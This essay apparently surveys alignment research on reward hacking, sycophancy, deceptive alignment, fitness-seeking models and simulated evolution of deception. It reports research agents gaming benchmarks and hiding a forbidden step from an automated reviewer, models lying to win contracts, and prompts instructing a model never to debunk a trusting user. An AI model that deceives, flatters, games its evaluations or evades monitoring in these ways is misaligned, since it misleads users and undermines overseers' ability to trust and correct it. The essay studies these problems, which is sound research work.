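The table shows the highest-scoring prompt in each environment. For the hinted questions, it covers hints hidden in what looked like grading code.

| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
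| Hinted questions | 0.90 | 0.38 | 98% |
| Targeted sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chains | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

These prompts described the hacks openly. The word-chain prompt told the model never to "express doubt about your own answer". The sycophancy prompt explained how to recognise a trusting user and told the model never to debunk that user's beliefs.

Reinforcement learning taught models the same hacks, but the models mentioned them less consistently in their reasoning. The difference was greatest for word chains. Among models that hacked frequently, the reasoning revealed the hack about 1% of the time, compared with 93% for prompts when the researchers had asked GEPA to look for hacks. Without that request, GEPA found the hack much less often, and the prompts from the one run that hacked frequently revealed it 32% of the time.

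A developer can delete a strategy once it is in writing. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model remove the hacking instructions and keep the rest. In the word-chain environment, this reduced the average hacking rate from 47% to 25% and raised the true reward from 0.39 to 0.49. When they instead told the model to remove exploits in general, the rate fell only to 43%, because the model didn't classify an instruction to leave out criticism as a hack. In the other two environments, the general request worked about as well as the specific one.

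The method suits hacks that are simple enough to state. A model can copy a hint or flatter a user without working anything out, so it doesn't need to mention the trick in its reasoning. A prompt has to convey the trick, which is easy to do with a plain instruction. A complicated coding exploit may not fit in a single prompt, but it usually requires written reasoning, where a monitor may already find it.

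Even simple hacks don't always appear in the prompt. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model rarely criticised itself regardless of its instructions, so a prompt didn't have to discourage criticism. Another prompt led the model to support delusions just by telling it to use words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance".

Prompt optimisation can also be less effective than changing the weights, as no prompt fully matched the reward from reinforcement learning in two of the three environments. Prompt optimisation may be most useful for finding faults in a reward before training a model on it, because it can take far fewer attempts. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many to reach its final reward.

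### Automated research on measurable failures

AI systems can now search for remedies. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them on small open models, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt.

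The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks for each problem. The score on one benchmark was

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score),

which is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. The overall score was the geometric mean. A method that achieved 80% on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by neglecting one benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability.

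On all ten problems, the top-ranked method improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples and brought its scores on the ten problems close to those of the released model.

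The agents' best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers on all seven problems for which the researchers had submitted any. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result is still striking, given that the agents cost about $4 an hour to run.

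Monitoring also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, which Chen and colleagues excluded. Some agents resubmitted the same method in the hope that random variation would raise its score. Others built training data to imitate a benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. The agents never saw the test questions, which limited how much they could gain. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors detected.

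These ten problems are measurable because tests that expose them already existed. The deception benchmarks detect false statements that contradict the model's beliefs, which requires some way of finding out what it believes. The sycophancy benchmarks measure whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, so their designers need to know the correct answer.

That excludes problems where people can't reliably tell a good result from one that only looks good. Chen and colleagues give the examples of supervising systems whose work is too hard for people to judge, and getting a model to reveal what it knows when nobody can check. An automated researcher working on these problems could make mistakes that its human supervisors would approve. If its reward depended on their approval, training could also favour research that merely looked convincing.

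## Evolutionary models of language models (2019 to 2026)

Better rewards change which behaviour training favours, but a model could earn a perfect reward while pursuing something else. In the usual example, human evolution, natural selection favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who enjoy sex and often use contraception. Since 2019 researchers have used this comparison to predict which goals trained networks will develop. Others have run simulations in which language models, or simple stand-ins for them, compete and adapt.

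### The argument from human evolution

A trained network may repeat behaviour that earned reward, or it may search through possible plans for the ones that best serve some objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a network that searches in this way a mesa-optimiser. Training selects the network according to reward, but the network selects its actions according to its own objective, which may not match the reward. The paper compares training to evolution and the network to the human brain.

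In a simple example, an agent earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze, and in every training maze the doors are red. An agent that looks for doors and one that looks for red things earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either. They behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects. The failure comes from the training mazes, in which doors and redness always appeared together. The reward measures the goal exactly, so this isn't reward hacking.

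Hubinger and colleagues worried most about what they called deceptive alignment. A capable network with the wrong objective might work out that it is in training and behave well so that training does not change that objective. Its good behaviour would then be a false signal to its developers.

They put little weight on evolution. In a footnote, they call it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and say they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely more heavily on the analogy in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes it as a cautionary tale for anyone who hopes to get friendly AI by repeatedly selecting for friendly responses. One of the book's examples is sucralose, which satisfies an evolved taste for sugar without supplying the energy.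 Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that engineers won't be able to predict what a trained AI will care about.

### How genomes differ from networks

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that comparing evolution to gradient training matches up the wrong processes. He explains that evolution adjusts a genome, which sets up a learning process, and each brain then learns its own connections from scratch, whereas gradient training adjusts a network's weights directly. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution makes one.

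Pope treats ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs, with the same learning process but different data. A woman in a modern city who uses contraception learned what she wants there, not on the savannah. The difference between ancestral and modern humans therefore doesn't show how a trained network will behave in a new environment.

Pope mainly argues against the "sharp left turn", the prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead and methods for keeping it safe will stop working. People who expect this often point to how quickly human abilities outpaced evolution. Pope attributes that speed to culture. Humans pass on some of what they learn, while other animals lose nearly all of it when they die. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived each generation, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. AI developers don't delete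 what a model has learned after every small step, so they have no such bottleneck to remove.

*The evolution argument sucks*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that it may have been impossible for evolution to produce a genome that makes adults want something as abstract as genetic fitness, whatever they experience while growing up. Developers would face the same difficulty if they tried to set a model's goals by choosing only its architecture and training settings, but nobody does this.

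Under simplifying assumptions, such as a fixed fitness function and a genome made of continuous numbers, natural selection is equivalent to a noisy form of gradient descent. This equivalence doesn't answer Pope's objection, which is about what the two processes update rather than how they update it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected to Pope's claim that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI. Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that understanding one development in human history doesn't make the rest of evolution irrelevant, and that the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. Pope had imagined a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. In a comment on the *Response*, he argued that other carmakers can learn nothing from these explosions because their cars have no landmines.

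Mowshowitz is right that one explained case doesn't settle the matter, but Pope's objection about values still stands. Evolution is better compared to reward design. It tuned a learning process in one environment, and that process now runs in another, much as a developer might design a reward on small tasks and then use it on much larger ones.

Whether humans failed by evolution's standard is also debatable. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that human intelligence greatly increased our genetic fitness, and there are now about eight billion of us. A commenter on the LessWrong essay replied that people clearly have more children than chance would produce but far fewer than they could. Both statements are true, but neither shows how likely a network is to pursue the wrong thing.

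Another commenter restated the argument without evolution. Training finds weights that score well, but the score doesn't show how they do so, so nobody can safely infer what the network will do in unfamiliar situations. The red doors already illustrate this. Evolution adds a real case in which selection for one thing produced creatures that pursue others, but experiments on networks are much better evidence of how often this happens in networks.

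### Does a model want its reward?

If training selects for reward, one might expect it to produce models that want reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that this doesn't follow. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the update after an action is

change in weights = α · R · ∇ log π(action),

where α is the step size, R is the reward and the last term is the direction that makes the action more probable. R only sets how hard the update pushes. The network doesn't need to represent the reward, let alone want it.

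Suppose a robot earns a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. It strengthens thoughts about the reward only if the robot already had them and they influenced what it did. Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose the reward over the finished task when it could have only one. He doesn't expect most trained systems to become reward optimisers. He argues that evolution selected people for genetic fitness without making them pursue it, so selecting models for reward need not make them pursue reward.

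*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to Turner's claim that reward is not the target, reports the writer Gwern's argument that it is for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A clear example is a program that plans by searching for the highest predicted reward. Turner had limited his claim mostly to methods that don't plan this way.

Language models weaken Turner's argument in a different way, as he acknowledged in 2025. They are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so a model may well think about its reward early on, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen those thoughts. Prehistoric humans had no concept of a gene, so they couldn't have aimed to spread theirs. Later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided more with the grader in experiments, which suggests that this difference matters in practice.

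### Models that seek to stay selected

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) broadens the idea of a reward-seeker to that of a fitness-seeker, a model whose motives centre on doing well in training and evaluation. It might want a high reward on the current task, or want training to reinforce each of its actions, or want developers to deploy it whatever reward it earns. In the last case, the model wants its present way of thinking to keep being selected, which makes it more like a person who deliberately maximises copies of her genes than like the people evolution produced.

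Redwood Research argues that most fitness-seekers should be easier to handle than schemers, which hide a long-term goal that requires control over the world. Fitness-seekers' goals usually take few resources to satisfy, and one copy has little reason to protect another. A copy seeking immediate reward would report another copy's cheating if doing so earned a reward. Fitness-seekers also tend to reveal themselves early, because a model whose goals concern only the current task can't wait years for a better opportunity. A model that seeks to stay deployed is the exception, since it has a reason to hide its own faults and perhaps those of other copies.

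The most immediate danger is that a fitness-seeker puts effort into whatever somebody might check, producing work that only looks good. Redwood Research expects this to harm safety research more than capabilities research, where a developer can run an experiment and see whether scores rise. Developers might then have safety research that looks impressive but is unsound.

Other dangers require more capable models. One copy of a model might adopt an ambitious goal during deployment and spread it to other copies through shared memory. An outsider might offer a fitness-seeker what it seeks in return for help undermining its developers. A sufficiently powerful fitness-seeker might also take control as the most reliable way to keep its rewards, even if the developers would have provided them anyway.

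Some remedies rely on a model's fitness-seeking. If developers have always been honest about how they reward work, a fitness-seeker may respond to a description of a better reward alone. One model can also monitor another, since a reward-seeking monitor gains nothing by covering up for the other model. But neither remedy helps with work that nobody can assess, and monitoring becomes unreliable as models grow more capable.

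Redwood Research calls the analysis speculative. Models often cheat on tests, but a collection of learned tricks would explain much of this without a general motivation to be selected. The o3 results are better evidence of such a motivation, but they concern a preference for satisfying the grader and don't show that a model is motivated to remain deployed.

### A population of simulated models

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulates a population of models, whereas the arguments above concern what happens inside one model. Members of the population reproduce according to their test results, as if developers built each generation from the models that had scored best.

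Each simulated model is a set of "beliefs", not an actual language model. Each belief has a test signal, a, which is how good it looks on an alignment test, and a true value, v, which is how much good it does in the world. Each test question triggers some of a model's beliefs, and the model's fitness F is the average test signal of the triggered beliefs. The probability that a model becomes a parent is proportional to e^(βF), where β is the selection pressure, so true value has no effect on selection. With β = 5, a model whose fitness is 0.1 higher than another's is 1.65 times as likely to become a parent.

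Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it looks good and does harm, so that a > 0 and v < 0. In the first simulations, a and v follow bell curves centred on zero with a correlation of ρ. The share of deceptive beliefs at the start is then

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / (2π).

When the correlation ρ is zero, a quarter of beliefs are deceptive. At ρ = 0.5, arcsin(ρ) is π/6, so the share is 1/4 − 1/12, or about 17%. The share is about 10% at ρ = 0.8 and zero at ρ = 1.

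When Eicher ran the simulation with no correlation, the deceptive share ended at 34.7%. Selection had increased the proportion of beliefs that look good from half to about 70%, and roughly half of those were harmful. With perfect correlation, the deceptive share ended at zero and the average true value rose to 0.40.

*Evolution of Alignment and Values*, an earlier version of the paper, lists an intermediate correlation of ρ = 0.5 for the runs in which Eicher varied the selection pressure. The deceptive share rose slightly in these runs, from 17% to between 19% and 21%, but the average true value also rose, from zero to about 0.2. This is again the model of a goal plus an independent error. Test scores rose by about 0.4, and with a correlation of 0.5, half of that gain was real. The share of deceptive beliefs can therefore grow while selection still raises the average true value.

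Stronger selection (a higher β) made little difference to where these runs ended. The children were exact copies of their parents, so selection could only act on the models present at the start, and raising β mostly sped it up.

### A rise that mostly disappears

In later simulations Eicher drew the beliefs from three clusters:

| Cluster | Average true value | Average test signal |
|---|---|---|
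| Benign | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Neutral | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Deceptive | −0.7 | 0.7 |

Eicher compares two different measures in calling it troubling that a deceptive cluster of only 0.1 led to a final deceptive share of 0.318. The first is the size of a cluster, while the second counts every belief that looks good and does harm, whichever cluster it came from. With the spreads given in the earlier version, about 8% of benign beliefs, 31% of neutral ones and 91% of those in the deceptive cluster meet that definition.

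Counted in the same way, the starting share was already 27% to 30%, depending on how the program divided the rest between the other two clusters. The final share of 31.8% was only about 2 to 5 points higher, and results varied between runs by about 6 points. With a deceptive cluster of 0.5, the share began at 52% to 55% and ended at 55%. The share rose clearly only when a and v were unrelated, from 25% to 34.7%.

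Eicher then added mutation, which occasionally replaces one of a model's beliefs with another from the full pool. Under the strongest selection, this raised the final test score from 0.70 to 0.96. True value did not improve, averaging −0.058 under weak selection and −0.083 under strong selection.

The proxy rises while true value falls in this simulation, but the fall follows from the sizes of the clusters. The earlier version's settings include four deceptive beliefs for every three benign ones, and the test does not distinguish between them. Selection that removed every neutral belief and kept the others in proportion would leave an average value of −0.1. If benign beliefs had outnumbered deceptive ones, the same process would have raised true value. The simulation does show that mutation lets selection keep raising a score long after a population of exact copies would have stopped improving.

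### Changing the tests

Eicher's last simulations changed the tests over time. In one, evaluators added questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs. In another, they gradually got better at judging true value, which the program models as a rising correlation between a and v. A combined version used both changes and mutation. The table shows differences from a baseline with fixed tests and no mutation.

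| Change | Test score | True value | Deceptive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions | No clear change | −0.060 | Not reported |
| Better evaluators | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) | −0.044 |
| Both, with mutation | No clear change | +0.122 | −0.087 |

Only the combined version clearly raised true value while keeping test scores level. Eicher concludes that it improved all three measures, but his statistical test showed no change in test scores.

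Eicher attributes the result to the three changes working together. Better evaluators may be a simpler explanation. In the combined version, their target correlation was 0.95, up from 0.9 in the earlier version, and they improved slightly more often. Eicher didn't test the changes in pairs, so it isn't clear how much each one contributed.

He also treats the lower scores under better evaluators as a loss, which he calls economically destructive. But a more accurate test should lower the scores of models that had been getting credit for harmful beliefs. When the Qwen team penalised cheating, its agents' total pass rate fell similarly, while their honest pass rate rose.

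In practice, the difficulty is getting better evaluators at all. The program can raise the correlation at will because it has access to the true value of every belief, which developers don't have.

### Agents that bid for a contract

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had real language models compete for contracts. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a job and a client chose between them. Each bidder had a private profile with its true skills, price and timetable. The client saw only what the bidders said, while an auditor compared their statements with the profiles. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor, and its choices as client matched those of human experts 96% of the time.

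The paper concludes that agents drift towards deception as they evolve, but they already made false claims in the vast majority of bids before adapting to anything, so the rate had little room to rise. The six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single bids when their instructions did not mention deception, and in 90% to 98% when the instructions allowed it.

The scenarios help explain this. In the published example, a client wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder can do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days. The other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can meet both terms, and the client is instructed to consider whether a bidder explicitly promised to meet them. Telling the truth about the deadline or the price therefore counts against a bidder.

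Ying and colleagues use "evolution" to mean one round of reflection, in which an agent took part in a session, considered why it had won or lost, and rewrote its own instructions. Afterwards, Qwen's win rate rose from 12% to 56% when deception was allowed, and the share of its turns that contained a falsehood rose from 70% to 82%. The average number of false claims per session fell slightly, from 3.88 to 3.82. Ying and colleagues describe the result as an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that rare alternatives can't displace once a population has adopted it. They couldn't test this because their experiment had no population and no reproduction.

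The win rates are also hard to interpret. The client was supposed to choose one of two bidders, so their rates should add up to 100%. In the single bids used as the baseline, they add up to at most 16%, and the paper doesn't explain who won the rest. An agent that won half its contests would merely match its opponent, and only Qwen reached that level after reflecting.

In tests with ten scenarios and three models, some agents received advice before rewriting their instructions. Gemini won every contract when advised to win honestly, but about 40% of its turns still contained falsehoods, and it made more separate false claims than agents without advice. The researchers then took strategies developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every time with strategies developed under advice to deceive, while Qwen won 67% of the time with the one developed under advice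 to win honestly. Since agents advised to win honestly still lied, this is weak evidence that honesty transfers badly.

The agents' self-reports may be more informative. Without advice to deceive, the agents recognised all the deception the auditor found in their bids. After that advice, Gemini missed about a third of the deception the auditor found, and agents often explained their false claims as bluffing or following instructions. Agents' reports of their own deception may therefore become less reliable after they learn to succeed by deceiving.

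### Training models to win an audience

Batu El and James Zou tested something closer to selection in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They trained language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social-media posts. Simulated audiences chose the versions they preferred, and training favoured the winners. The main results were these:

| Task | Gain | Change in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
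| Elections | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

Falsehoods increased even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The last figure is a relative increase. If 2% of posts had contained disinformation before training, just under 6% would contain it afterwards. The percentages can't show whether false claims became common or remained fairly rare.

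This study is better evidence than the bidding study that competition can increase deception, because it compares models before and after training and their starting rates of deception left room for change. The gains were modest, though, and some may have come from better writing rather than from the falsehoods.

The model couldn't improve the product or the candidate, so it could win only by changing the description. The audience couldn't try the product or check a claim before choosing, and nobody returned a purchase. Like the unrelated robots competing for food, a model gained only when it won, and it lost nothing when its audience made a bad choice. A shop that depended on returning customers would put some pressure on the model to be honest.

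### Natural selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, extended the argument to the whole industry in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in how many copies each variant leaves. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions, because developers produce many versions and build new ones from those that succeed, while customers abandon the rest. He expects competition between companies, and between armies, to favour systems that deceive, acquire power and protect themselves, even if nobody intends that outcome. His reason is that an organisation that insists on safer systems may lose to one that doesn't.

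Small advantages can add up. Suppose 1% of the systems in use deceive their customers, and each round of development copies them 10% more often than honest ones. The ratio of deceptive to honest systems then grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, and deceptive systems make up half the total after about 48 rounds. But if customers or regulators also catch and withdraw a share q of the deceptive systems each round, the ratio grows by

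1.1 × (1 − q).

It shrinks once q exceeds about 9%. A fairly weak check would therefore be enough if it caught all kinds of deception equally. If it always misses one kind, that kind keeps its full advantage and eventually takes over, as the fast replicators did in Ofria's experiment.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems may satisfy the minimal definition of natural selection, but they think domestication is a better comparison. Wolves evolved without anyone's supervision, whereas people bred dogs for traits such as obedience. Developers and customers can likewise choose systems that are docile and useful, even in a ruthless market. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they began to reproduce and compete without human supervision.

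Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, also thinks breeding is a better comparison than natural selection. He imagines humans being bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction. He thinks this would plausibly keep working far beyond current human abilities if the smartest of the friendly humans kept careful control of the process.

However, breeders can only select for traits they can observe. People who bred dogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Customers who choose AI systems for their price and convincing answers are selecting for those traits. Hendrycks's prediction is most plausible where deception helps a system win customers and the harm is hard to trace. Domestication seems the better model where buyers can see the harm and switch to another system.

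The 2025 GPT-4o update had elements of both. Users gave flattering responses higher ratings, but the flattery was obvious enough that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.
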